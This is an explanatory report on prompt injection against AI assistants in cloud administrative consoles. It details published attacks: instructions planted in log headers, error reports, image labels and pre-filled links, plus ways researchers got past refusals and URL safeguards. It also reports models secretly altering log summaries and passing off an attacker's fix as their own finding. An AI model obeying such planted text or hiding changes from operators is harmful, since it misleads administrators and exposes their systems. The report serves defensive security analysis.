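# Prompt injection against AI assistants in administrative and cloud management consoles

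## Assistants inside administrative consoles, and what prompt injection is

An administrative console is the interface, usually a web page, from which an organisation manages its cloud resources, accounts or security tools. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have each built AI assistants into their consoles. The assistant typically opens from a button or chat panel and uses a large language model. It can look up the state of the organisation's systems and sometimes change it. Prompt injection is text crafted to make such a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the vendor (the company that built the assistant) or the operator (the person signed in to the console with administrative rights). The weakness comes from how the assistant's software assembles the model's input.

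Suppose an operator opens a storage bucket, a named container for files, in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) console. The page displays an error because the operator lacks permission to list the bucket's contents. Next to the error is a button labelled "Diagnose with Amazon Q", which refers to Amazon Q Developer, the console's assistant. AWS has used this error as an example to explain what happens after the click. The software sends the model the error message, the page's web address and the role the operator signed in under (in AWS, a role is a named set of permissions). It extracts the region and the bucket's name from the address. It may also send whatever is on the operator's screen at that moment, including the contents of text fields. The model then writes a short analysis of the cause.

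A second click, on "Help me resolve", starts a longer search. The system identifies the information it still lacks and queries the account for it, in this case the policies on the bucket and on the operator's role. These read-only queries are needed because the same error can have different causes. An administrator may never have granted the permission, or a rule on the bucket may explicitly deny it. The model then uses the collected information to write numbered steps. In AWS's sample answer, the steps are to edit the role's policy, allow listing for this bucket, save the change and reload the page. Ordinary code then corrects the model's common mistakes, such as malformed resource identifiers.

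### How the model's input comes together

The operator in this example typed nothing, yet the model received a long text. Part of it was the vendor's standing instructions, which are placed before every request and don't appear on the operator's screen. They cover what the assistant is for, what it should refuse, and which tools it has. A tool is a function that the assistant can call, such as a log search, a resource query or a command.

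Google Cloud publishes a fuller list of inputs for its own assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist. They include the customer's project and organisation identifiers, the address of the current page and all visible text on it, and a memory of earlier sessions. Administrators and users can also add persistent instructions, for instance to explain the company's naming conventions. Sharing of the current page is on by default, but users can switch it off. The assistant works in a loop, calling a tool, assessing the result and deciding on the next call. The input therefore grows while the request is running, and an early result can influence which records the assistant fetches later.

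| Part of the input | Whose words it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The vendor's | The assistant's task, limits and tools |
| Standing instructions | Those of the customer's administrators and users | House rules for naming servers |
| Question | Normally the operator's | "Why can't I list this bucket?" |
| Current page | The platform's, plus those of anyone who named or described what it displays | Error message, web address, visible text |
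| Retrieved records | Those of documentation writers, of programs and of people who send those programs requests | Help articles, telemetry |
| Tool results | Those of whoever wrote the settings or records in question | A bucket's policy |
| Memory | Possibly any of the above, from an earlier session | A summary of last week's fault |

In the table, "telemetry" means the logs, measurements and request traces that a computer system records about itself. The operator has least control over this part of the input, because outsiders can add text to it just by using the system.

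Assistants sometimes start work without being asked a question. For example, a Google Cloud customer can set an alert to start a background investigation, in which the assistant analyses the logs and drafts an explanation of the root cause.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model processes text as one sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text. The vendor's instructions and lines from a log are both part of that sequence. Developers use special tokens to mark where the vendor's part ends and the user's begins, and they train the model to give the vendor's part priority. The model therefore tends to follow the vendor's instructions first, but nothing enforces this. Any earlier token can influence the next one the model writes, and no separate mechanism stops the model from treating a sentence in a log as an instruction.

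Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a related problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into an input such as a web form, and poorly written software inserts it into the command it is building. The standard fix is to send the database the command first, with a placeholder for the value, and then send the value separately. Because the database has already parsed the command when the value arrives, it treats the value as data, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent step that fixes its instructions before it processes the rest of the text.

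An assistant that disregarded every instruction it found in data would be close to useless for troubleshooting, because error messages can contain advice the user needs. The error message in AWS's example includes instructions to get the permissions updated and then refresh the page. In another AWS example, the user tries to delete a bucket that still has files in it, and the message points to the way to delete them all. The model therefore has to determine each time which instructions should shape its answer, using text that the attacker may have helped to write.

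The assistant may well judge correctly most of the time, but that is a weak guarantee when its output can steer production systems. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language-model agents in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that once people operate tools through language, they can no longer assume that language is a harmless interface.

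### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker's instructions reach the assistant as the user's own request, whether the user typed them, pasted them or followed a link that pre-filled them. The user isn't necessarily the attacker. An administrator who copies a "useful diagnostic prompt" from a forum into the chat panel may be submitting a stranger's instructions as their own request.

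In indirect injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the assistant reads while doing a legitimate task. For example, an operator asks why a website is slow, and the assistant searches the site's logs. The results include an instruction that an outsider put there by sending the site a request, and the operator may never see it.

In both cases the attacker's text is the payload. It can be a direct instruction to the model, but a false claim may also work, such as a log entry stating that a particular fault has a specific known fix. Such an entry looks like the evidence the assistant was searching for.

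The payload's entry point determines which filters might catch it. A guardrail is a separate filter, often a classifier, that scans a model's input or output for attacks or banned content. Microsoft's assistant for its Azure cloud has a similar filter, and *Ushering in the Era of Agentic Cloud Operations with Azure Copilot* (anniepearl, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the order of the assistant's steps. A request first goes through content filtering. The software then works out what the user wants, which resources are in view and what permissions the user has, and only after that selects and runs tools or agents. A filter at the first step can stop a hostile request but not a hostile log entry, because no tool has fetched the entry yet. To catch the entry, a vendor must scan again after each fetch.

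### Explaining, proposing and carrying out

How much damage an injection can do depends heavily on what the assistant is allowed to do. The least powerful assistants only read records and explain them to the operator. Others propose a change, as a command, a script or a list of steps, which the operator must then apply. The most powerful assistants make the change themselves, with or without asking the operator to approve it first.

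Bilal and colleagues give this idea a more formal shape, which they call an autonomy ladder. They describe each rung *k* as

$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}}, \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}}, \mathcal{G}_k)$$

where the first term stands for the tools that only read, the second for the tools that can write changes, and the third for gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rules for undoing a change. Within the second term they separate the ability to draft a change from the ability to apply it. Their review of 185 records, with searches up to August 2026, found fairly strong evidence for assistants that read and diagnose. The evidence became much less complete as systems approached configuration changes and unsupervised operation.

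The middle level is easy to underrate. In Google Cloud's tutorial, the user asks for a command that gives a group of developers permission to view a project, then types "Change that to editor access," and the assistant returns a new command. The two commands look almost the same, but the second lets the group change the project as well as view it. AWS's sample answer was also an instruction to widen a role's permissions, and it was correct. An operator therefore cannot recognise a malicious proposal by the type of action, because legitimate proposals also grant access and delete data.

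### The products in late 2026

Azure Copilot, formerly Microsoft Copilot in Azure, is the clearest case of a product that has moved from answering questions to taking actions. The newer name was still current on Microsoft's site in November 2026, when *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Ulag, 2026) presented that year's additions to Azure. The move came on 18 November 2025, when anniepearl described the earlier product as a conversational assistant for exploring Azure and getting questions answered, and announced agents that plan and execute actions on the user's behalf. The change was perhaps less sharp than announced, since Microsoft's *Managing access to Copilot in Azure*, a training page that still uses the old name, already mentions that the assistant asks for confirmation before it makes changes. The new element was agents that could work through a task in several steps.

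Customers at first had to apply to use these agents in preview. The agents cover six areas: migration, deployment, observability (monitoring running systems), optimisation, resiliency and troubleshooting. Microsoft's *Rethinking cloud operations with agentic observability* (2026) announced general availability of the observability agent on 23 June 2026. The AI Wire's *Azure Copilot to offer direct access to specialized agents in August 2026* (2026), a news item based on a Microsoft post, reported that the company was dropping the preview sign-up for four of the others that August.

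Microsoft states that the agents perform no action without approval. Sanfilippo (2025), an outside analyst, describes the same rule in *Azure Copilot Agents Simplify Azure Operation, Optimization*, updated in August 2026. He also writes that the observability agent can run autonomously and continuously, and can recommend and apply fixes. The two statements are compatible if the agent investigates alone and waits for a person's approval before it changes anything, but it would still read telemetry when no operator is watching.

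Gemini Cloud Assist answers questions about a customer's Google Cloud resources, investigates faults, and writes commands and configuration code for the operator to copy. Google Cloud also advertises it as a way to provision and manage whole architectures through conversation, so it spans more than one level.

AWS describes two forms of Amazon Q in its console, a chat panel and the diagnose button. In the panel, an operator can report that a load balancer is returning errors, for example, and Amazon Q gives likely causes and step-by-step instructions, according to AWS's *Asking Amazon Q to troubleshoot your resources*. The button works much as in the opening example. According to AWS's *Diagnosing common errors in the console with Amazon Q Developer*, it diagnoses errors in five services, as well as permission errors on every page of the console. With both the panel and the button, the operator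 applies the fix. AWS is retiring the Amazon Q plug-ins for programmers' editors in April 2027, but its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* exempts the console version.

Azure SRE Agent is a separate Microsoft product named after site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running. It investigates incidents in Azure and can apply fixes. Customers can configure it to apply them on its own or only after a person approves them.

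Microsoft Security Copilot helps security teams by summarising incidents, explaining suspicious scripts and writing search queries. It is available in its own portal and inside Microsoft's consoles for threat detection, identity and device management.

In July 2026, Microsoft also made an agent for administering Microsoft 365, its office software, generally available (Microsoft, 2026). This agent, too, requires approval before it makes changes.

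### How a console differs from a public chatbot

Anyone can try prompt injection on a public chatbot, but often the only result is an embarrassing reply. An assistant in an administrative console can read privileged data. Microsoft says Azure Copilot grounds its answers in subscriptions, resources, policies and operational history. The assistant generally reads this data through the operator's own permissions, though some background functions use an account of their own. Vendors present the reliance on the operator's permissions as a safeguard, which it is for an ordinary employee, but it excludes very little when the operator is an administrator with wide permissions.

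Another difference is that a troubleshooting assistant has to read logs, error messages and tickets to find faults, and people outside the organisation write part of their contents. The operator cannot keep this outside text from reaching the assistant by asking careful questions.

The person reading the assistant's answer also has the authority to act on it. If a chatbot tells a member of the public to open a network port, usually nothing happens, but an operator can open it within a minute and has a strong reason to hurry during an outage. Sanfilippo says one benefit of Azure Copilot's agents is that they lower the skill needed to diagnose and fix problems, and Google Cloud offers a security function expressly for people who are not security specialists. This probably helps on most days, but it also means that some of the people who receive these answers have the permissions to carry them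 out and lack the experience to notice when one is wrong.

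## How outsiders' text reaches the assistant through logs and other records

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes the best-documented case of indirect injection through a console's logs. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, planted a phishing link in an answer from Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. They told Google on 19 December 2024, and Google declared the flaw fixed on 5 March 2025, according to an advisory Tenable published later that month, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Tenable published the full account on 30 September 2025. The researchers used the live product, but the victim was a mock one they had set up.

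### From a web request to a phishing link

The researchers had noticed that Gemini's log summaries drew on the raw text of log entries as well as on metadata.

The researchers targeted a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs whenever a request arrives at the program's web address. A web request carries headers, labelled fields of information for the server, including a User-Agent header that identifies the visitor's browser. The browser normally fills in this header, but anyone who writes a request by hand can put other text there. The researchers put in an instruction to Gemini and needed no account or password to send it. Google Cloud then recorded the request, including the header, in the victim's logs.

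Nothing else happened until someone on the victim's side consulted the log. The researchers, who also played this part, opened Log Explorer, the console page for searching logs, and asked Gemini to summarise the entry. The summary contained the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page, a fake page for collecting passwords. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes it as a "Google phishing page". Such a link has a fair chance of working inside Google's own console, where a request to sign in again would surprise few people. In the researchers' video, the attacker obtains the victim's credentials.

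An operator could trigger the attack by pressing the "Explain this log entry" button or by asking any question that made Gemini search the logs. Tenable's examples include asking for the latest run of a function and reporting that an app works for the operator but fails for some users. An operator who presses the button has selected the entry and has it on the screen, whereas the assistant chooses which entries to read when it answers a question.

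### How the text left its field and stayed out of sight

A log entry in Google Cloud is a structured record of named fields, with text values in quotation marks and groups of fields in curly brackets. The researchers began their text with the characters that normally close the User-Agent value and the brackets around it. This made the record appear to end early, so the instruction that followed appeared to be outside it, where the user's request for a summary might appear. Tenable says the trick was meant to make Gemini read the injection as separate from the log entry.

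A stray quotation mark or bracket can mislead the model without damaging the log. A database can store the character as part of a longer value because it keeps track of where the value ends. The model receives only the characters, so it may mistake the stray one for the end of the value.

Beside the summary, the console showed the beginning of the prompt sent to the model. Operators could see the rest, including the injected text, by expanding a section called "Additional prompt details". Few would have had a reason to, since people ask for a summary to avoid reading the raw entry. Tenable calls this arrangement "stealth by design", which is a little unfair because collapsing long prompts is an ordinary way to keep a page uncluttered. In this case, though, it hid the only visible evidence of the injection.

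### Ten services and one request per target

The published demonstration used a Cloud Function, but Tenable states that the same header can carry an injection into any Google Cloud service that is open to the public network. It names ten:

- Cloud Functions, Cloud Run, App Engine and Compute Engine, which run customers' programs;
- Cloud Endpoints, API Gateway and Load Balancing, which receive traffic and pass it on to those programs;
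- Pub/Sub, which carries messages between programs;
- Cloud Storage, which holds files;
- Vertex AI Endpoints, through which customers offer machine-learning models.

The attacker only has to reach the service over the network. The attack can work even if the service's access rules refuse the request, presumably because refused requests can be logged too.

This makes the attack easy to repeat. An attacker could "spray" it, in Tenable's word, by sending the same request to every public Google Cloud service they can find. They would not need to know who owns a service, which employees run it or what it does. A phishing email needs an address and a recipient who opens it, whereas here the operator fetches the attacker's text during their own work, possibly days later. Most of the planted entries would expire before any assistant read them, but each one takes only a single web request. An attacker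 could probably improve the odds by making the request fail, since operators tend to look up failures.

### What the researchers showed and what they inferred

The test on the mock victim showed that text from a stranger's request could pass through the log into Gemini's input and that Gemini could then include the stranger's link in its summary. Neither publication gives a success rate. The idea that an attacker could spray such requests at many targets is an inference from the fact that they need no credentials.

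The more alarming scenario is also an inference. Tenable suggests that an injected instruction could make Gemini list all of an organisation's public resources, or look for mistakes in its permissions, and then put the findings into a link. Tenable says this "should be possible" because Gemini has permission to query Google's inventory of a customer's resources. That is a sound reason for concern, but the researchers do not report having done it with Cloud Assist. The same publication does describe a successful attack that sent a user's saved personal information to the researchers' server, but that attack used the web-browsing tool of Google's general Gemini assistant, a related product.

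The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, which seems about right for what was demonstrated. Google responded by no longer displaying working links in log summaries. This made the phishing link harmless, but neither account suggests that it kept attackers' text out of the model's input.

The same researcher also tried the idea on Microsoft's assistant. *Read Between The Logs* (Liv, 2025), the abstract of a July 2025 talk, reports that Azure Copilot "does not yet seem to be mature enough to be susceptible". That assessment is out of date, because four months after the talk Microsoft announced the agents that investigate faults and carry out plans.

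### Why a correctly formatted entry can carry the attack

Attackers were tampering with logs long before language models read them. In classic log injection, the attacker corrupts the log's format. Many logs are plain text files with one event per line. If a program records failed sign-ins in such a file and copies the attempted username without checking it, an attacker can submit a username that contains a line break followed by a fake entry showing a successful sign-in by somebody else. The file then shows two events where there was one, and a person or program reading it cannot easily tell that the second is fake.

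Programmers know to prevent this by having the program encode line breaks and other special characters before it writes them, or store each value in a separate field. The made-up line then appears as part of an odd username instead of as a separate log entry.

The Gemini injection resembles the classic attack because its opening characters imitated the end of a field. Careful encoding might have helped, but Tenable published no comparison with a version that stayed inside its field. Experiments in LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* suggest that an attacker does not need to break out of the field, so encoding alone may not prevent such injections.

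These were laboratory tests by a consultant at a security company. He took log entries from a web server, from SSH (a service for signing in to computers remotely) and from Windows, and gave them to three unnamed models that had been told to summarise logs for security analysts. The entries were properly formed. Each event produced one entry, and the attacker's text stayed in the field where it belonged, mostly with underscores in place of spaces. The text told the model to replace the address of the computer that had sent the request and not to mention the change. All three models complied. The article shows only one answer for each injection, so the tests establish that a well-formed entry can carry an attack, but not how often such an attack succeeds.

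The classic defence preserves the boundary between one value and the next. That is enough for a conventional program, which never acts on the meaning of a username. A language model does process the meaning, so it still reads an instruction written in a username, even after perfect encoding. All of LevelBlue's entries would have passed a check that they were well formed.

Limits on length help somewhat more. PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that is a related product rather than part of a console. OpenClaw logged the headers of incoming connections without filtering them, and its developers responded by cleaning the values and shortening them. Documented limits are not always enforced, though. The consultant at LevelBlue had read that Windows usernames are limited to 20 characters, but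 when he tried to sign in with 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field, Windows logged all 240. Microsoft decided this did not need an immediate fix. An attacker can also split a long instruction across several records, as Tenable's researchers did with planted search queries in their attack on Google's personalised search.

### Who can write to the records

If the format offers so little protection, the more useful thing to know about a record is who can put words into it.

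| Who writes the text | What they can write | When the assistant reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitors | Request headers, requested web addresses, attempted usernames, error messages | When it searches logs or explains an alert |
| Customers | Support tickets and their attachments | When it summarises a ticket or looks for related complaints |
| Insiders and suppliers | Names and tags of resources, labels on software packages, build output, code-review text | When it looks up a resource, reads the current page or explains a failed build |

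#### Anonymous visitors

The evidence is strongest for this group. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that attackers control many of the fields in security logs, including browser identifications, web addresses, request contents, and DNS queries, which look up the network address for a site's name. Not all of these fields reach an assistant, because companies usually collect their security logs in a central system, known as a SIEM, and software may drop, shorten or rearrange parts of them on the way. Seymour's project, presented in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, therefore catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive into a production SIEM, then tests whether text in each one reaches and steers the agents that read from the SIEM.

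The Gemini test is the documented console case for request headers. There is also one for requested addresses: GrafanaGhost, an attack on the AI features of the monitoring console Grafana, which the security company Noma published in April 2026. Noma and Grafana's vendor, Grafana Labs, disagree about how serious it is. Grafana Labs (2025) describes a built-in assistant that can query logs and traces of requests. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, the attacker needs no login and starts with a specially composed web address that gets hidden instructions to the assistant through Grafana's logs. The model at first recognised the instructions and refused, but Noma then found a keyword that made it treat them as legitimate.

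Noma says the rest of the attack, which ends in a data leak, needs no action from the user. Grafana Labs disputes this in a reply that SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* also carries, saying that a user would have to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned about them. The company fixed the flaw Noma reported and says there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. Its reply refers to malicious instructions contained in logs, so it disputes how easily the assistant would obey them, not how they would get there.

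Even when a firewall blocks a request, the text in it can reach an AI assistant through the firewall's log. In August 2026 the security company Tenet presented a set of attacks called GhostJacking, one of which uses the logs of a firewall from Cloudflare, a company that filters and routes traffic for websites. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's recommended settings block the malicious request and log it word for word. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to review the blocked event, the agent reads the instructions in it.

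The Cloudflare test used programming agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, not console assistants. Tenet had connected them to Cloudflare through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data, but a console assistant that reads the same firewall log would receive the same text. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a connection to Cloudflare that might be vulnerable.

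An anonymous attacker has more room to write in an error message than in a header. Datadog and Sentry collect error reports from their customers' websites. Some of these reports come from the visitor's browser, so the web page has to contain a key or address for sending them, and anyone can copy it. An attacker can use it to report an error that never happened and write both the description and a proposed solution. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry, according to SC Media. Sentry's identifiers, at least, are public by design, so their exposure is not a leak.

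Claude Code was again the reader in the Datadog test, but the Sentry test involved Sentry's own assistant, Seer. Seer analysed the fake error, adopted the attacker's proposed solution as its own finding, and passed it to Cursor, which had asked for the analysis. This is close to a console case because Seer belongs to the service that holds the records, although the damage occurred in the connected agent. The test also shows how an outsider's text can lose its attribution, since Cursor received the proposal as Sentry's analysis, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger's error report.

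The only evidence for injection through attempted usernames comes from LevelBlue's laboratory tests with SSH and Windows. The route still deserves attention because strangers can fill in the username field on any service with a sign-in page, and security teams want failed attempts logged.

#### Customers

The assistant reads support tickets when an operator asks for a summary or when it looks for complaints that might explain a fault. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), lists tickets among the records that attackers can use, along with fraud alerts and mailboxes for reporting abuse and phishing. This is an expert's warning and does not describe an attack on a console assistant.

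The warning is plausible because tickets are long and free in form, so the attacker doesn't have to squeeze an instruction into a technical field. Tickets also consist largely of requests. An instruction to reset a password would look out of place in a browser's identification string but is normal in a ticket, so a filter that searched for imperative sentences would flag nearly every honest customer. The organisation usually knows which account sent a ticket, which may deter some attackers, but often anyone can open an account for free. Staff also forward messages they suspect to mailboxes for phishing reports, so an assistant that sorts such a mailbox works mainly on text written by attackers.

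#### Insiders and suppliers

Employees and contractors write much of what a console displays, including the names, tags and descriptions of servers. This text enters the assistant's input when the assistant looks up a resource or when the console sends it the visible text of the current page. Tenable mentions resource metadata as another possible source of injections but reports no test of it. An attacker of this kind already needs some access, so the attack is only useful if the person who later consults the assistant has more. For example, a contractor who may only create test servers could put instructions for an administrator's assistant in a server's name.

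Suppliers' text arrives with the software that an organisation installs. The clearest case is DockerDash, an attack on Ask Gordon, the assistant in Docker's tools for packaging and running programs. Docker distributes programs as images, and whoever publishes an image writes its descriptive labels. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a single malicious label was enough for the attack. Ask Gordon read the instruction in the label and forwarded it to a gateway, which executed it with the available tools. Noma also found this flaw. According to SecurityWeek's summary of its findings, the flaw arose because the assistant treated all image metadata as safe background information, and the gateway treated whatever the assistant sent as authorised by the user. Docker released a fix in November 2025. Ask Gordon runs in a developer's desktop program and command line rather than an administrative console,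 but its users do much the same thing as an operator who asks a console assistant about an unfamiliar resource.

Build output and code-review text can also carry injected instructions. A supplier's package can print any message during installation, and an assistant that has to explain a failed build will read it. This risk is inferred from how builds work, and this report has no example of it from a console. For code review, there is a known flaw in a related product, Microsoft's software development platform Azure DevOps, in which the injected instructions were in the text of a pull request (a proposed change to a program).

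One carrier fits none of the three groups, because its author is an intruder who already controls a computer in the organisation. Nakajima (2026) cites a case from the security company Sygnia involving PowerShell, the command language of Windows. PowerShell commands can include comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the command. Security tools log the whole command, including the comments, so the intruder could get text into the logs without breaking into the tools. In this case, instructions in the comments altered the summaries that the tools' AI features wrote.

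## Crafted prompts entered as the operator's own: typed requests and pre-filled links

An attacker can get crafted text to the assistant as the operator's own request, instead of planting it in a log or a ticket. The damage from this kind of direct injection depends mostly on who wrote the text. Most console assistants use delegated identity, meaning that they act with the signed-in operator's permissions. An operator who tricks the assistant in their own session therefore usually gains little, but a stranger who gets text into that session can gain a great deal.

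### Four kinds of prohibited output

Prohibited output is anything the assistant produces that breaks the rules of its vendor or of the organisation that uses it. In a console, it can be banned content, the assistant's hidden instructions, an answer outside its purpose, or unsafe administrative advice.

Banned content is material that the vendor prohibits everywhere, such as working malware. It mainly harms outsiders, who may become the malware's victims. The console adds little to the danger, since the same program would do the same damage if it came from a public chatbot. But the console makes the ban harder to apply. Microsoft Security Copilot exists partly to explain suspicious scripts, and a filter that blocked all discussion of malware would prevent it from doing so.

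Disclosing the hidden instructions harms the vendor first, and then other customers if an attacker learns which tools the assistant has and how they are safeguarded. This is somewhat worse in a console because the tools can reach servers and accounts. The input may also include the customer's own standing instructions, which could expose details of the organisation's systems that its administrators meant to keep from a junior employee or contractor.

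An answer outside the assistant's purpose might be a poem or advice about a divorce. The vendor pays for the computing time, and someone may act on bad advice. Console access has almost no effect on either harm.

An assistant might also give unsafe administrative advice, such as opening a database to the whole internet to fix a connection error. The reader can make the change at once, which could harm the organisation and the people whose data it holds. This kind of harmful output is also the hardest to define, because correct advice can widen access too. A filter trained to recognise malware or hate speech is not designed to flag a command that opens a port.

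### How people phrase direct prompts

A common approach is to claim false authority, such as a job with the vendor or emergency clearance. The console's software has a record of who signed in and under which role, but the model receives the claim as text and may give it weight anyway. Another approach is role play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a fictional character or as a computer system without rules. A model that refuses a plain request sometimes complies when the same request is part of a story.

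Splitting a request means asking for it in parts that each look harmless, then combining the answers. A filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing to block. Encoding works in a similar way. In 2024 the security researcher Michael Bargury obtained Microsoft Copilot's hidden instructions, which included a rule against discussing them. According to Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury asked Copilot to write them in a cipher that shifts each letter one place along the alphabet.

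A user can also present the request as maintenance or an authorised test. This form is probably the hardest for a console assistant to resist, because real operators carry out tests and repairs all day. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a laboratory test of eight models acting as cloud debugging agents, provides some evidence, though it is indirect because the attacker's text was in logs rather than typed as a request. GPT-4o resisted an entry marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials, but it obeyed another entry, which cited a made-up operating procedure, in all five of its trials. Shah reports the same tendency in other models that caught the obvious attacks, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran an injected command word for word.

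A news search found no published test of direct prompts on a console assistant, though one may exist, and vendors presumably run their own. The nearest evidence comes from related products. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test agent that researchers built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for making agents without programming. Simple prompts made the agent reveal credit card data and book a trip for $0. Typing such prompts was worthwhile because the agent could reach data and functions that its user had no right to. A console assistant with delegated identity would offer the same user much less.

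### The hidden instructions of Amazon Q Developer

The documented extraction from an Amazon product was from the Amazon Q Developer plug-in for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. The plug-in shares a name with the assistant in the AWS console, but it is a coding tool that runs on the developer's computer. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, a post on a security researcher's blog, mentions the extraction almost in passing, as the usual first step. The post includes neither the successful prompt nor the extracted text, so it is poor evidence of how hard the extraction was, though its casual tone suggests that it wasn't very hard.

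The post then lists the plug-in's tools, one of which could run commands on the computer, normally after asking the developer for consent. The researcher noticed that a harmless network command ran without this request, searched the plug-in's code for the reason, and found a list of commands that the plug-in treated as read-only and therefore safe. One was "find", which looks for files but can also start other programs. An instruction hidden in a source file could use "find" to run any program without consent.

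The extraction contributed little to this discovery because the decisive list was in code that every user had already downloaded. A console assistant runs on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can't inspect the code, so its own answers may be an attacker's best source of information. Disclosure could therefore matter more for a console assistant than it did for the plug-in.

### Links that fill in the prompt

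A web address can carry values for the site to use, usually after a question mark. Search engines receive search terms this way, and several AI assistants use a value called "q" to fill in the user's prompt. This makes it easy to share a useful question, but it also lets whoever writes a link choose the prompt that the assistant receives in the session of the person who clicks it.

*Reprompt* (January 2026), from the data-security company Varonis, describes such an attack on Microsoft Copilot Personal, a general consumer assistant. The link led to Microsoft's genuine site, where Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it and pressed Enter. Copilot usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, but the researchers got round this with a puzzle about a picture of a bird, whose solution was an address containing the victim's username. Copilot could also remove private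 data from an address before opening it. The researchers got past this safeguard by asking Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In one test, it removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but left it in on the second.

The link contained only the first instruction, which told Copilot to follow further instructions from the attacker's web page. Successive pages contained requests for the victim's location, everything Copilot had learned about the victim and a summary of their last conversation. The attack therefore began as direct injection and continued as indirect injection, and a filter that inspected only the link would have missed most of it. Varonis says the attack continued after the victim closed the tab. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version.

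Five months later the same company described a similar attack on the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). Its search page expected search terms in the link, but Copilot also followed them as instructions. Copilot could search the victim's email, calendar and company files. The researchers' link made it find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image, which sent the text to the attacker. Subject lines often contain sign-in codes, so a single subject line can be enough to break into another account. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

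It matters whether a link runs the prompt or only fills it in, because the user can read a filled-in prompt before pressing Enter. Varonis has described Copilot Personal both ways. The January report says that "q" ran the prompt immediately. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published in August, says that "q" only filled in the box and that a second, undocumented value was needed to run the prompt. Varonis doesn't explain the difference, but Microsoft may have changed the page in between.

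Users who read a prompt before submitting it can also miss text hidden in it. According to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, researchers at the security company Oasis found that a link to Claude.ai, Anthropic's general assistant, could fill in a prompt containing invisible text. The user saw only an innocent question, but pressing Enter sent the hidden text to the model too. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

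None of these products is a console assistant, and it is unclear whether any console assistant accepts prompts from links. The nearest case is Rovo, an assistant for Atlassian's workplace software, which includes the ticket system Jira. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could run a prompt in Rovo without a warning or a request for confirmation. The attacker didn't need to know where the victim worked, because Atlassian's site filled in the victim's default organisation if the link left it blank. Atlassian has fixed this too. The Hacker News lists a flaw that affected administrative settings more directly, in which malicious links to the coding tool Cursor could let non-administrators change budget controls. Its one-sentence description is too short to show how the attack worked.

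If a console assistant did accept such links, they would suit an attacker well. Their address would belong to the cloud provider, so filters for suspicious links would probably let them through, and operators are used to opening console links from alerts and colleagues. Even a link that carries no prompt can affect what the model receives. The diagnose button in the AWS console sends the model the address of the current page, which an attacker can choose by writing the link. No published test shows that text in the address can steer the model's answer.

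### Whether these failures count as vulnerabilities

Vendors accept some of these failures as security flaws and reject others. Under its December 2024 rules, Microsoft offered between $100 and $30,000 for reports of flaws in Copilot but excluded prompt injection that affected only the attacker. Its decisions have broadly followed that rule. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four problems in Copilot, including prompt injection that exposed its hidden instructions. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft replied that they did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities. SearchLeak, which let a stranger read someone else's email, received a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Microsoft (2025) also counts indirect injection among the AI vulnerabilities that people report to it.

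The rule makes sense when a user gets an assistant to write a rude poem. It is less convincing for hidden instructions and safeguards, because what an attacker learns in their own session can help them attack someone else. Varonis found the undocumented value in CoSnitch this way. The researchers asked Copilot how a prompt could run without the user's consent, and it answered that this was impossible. They kept asking why, and its explanation of the protections included the value. The researchers then built a working link with it. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it the following August.

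Shah reported that attacks in log entries got past Model Armor, a guardrail that Google sells to its cloud customers. Google, by contrast, answered that guardrail bypasses were out of scope "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is." A practical argument for this is that a classifier-based guardrail will always make some mistakes, and people could keep finding new ones and claiming rewards for as long as Google paid. But a stranger can write to a log, so the exclusion also covers bypasses that could harm someone other than the person who made them. Customers who rely on the filter would want to know that it misses a whole class of input.

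Google may still address the consequences of an attack that is out of scope for a reward. It fixed the phishing flaw that Tenable reported in Gemini Cloud Assist. Google seems to treat a demonstrated effect on a victim as a vulnerability and a filter's failure as a weakness to reduce over time.

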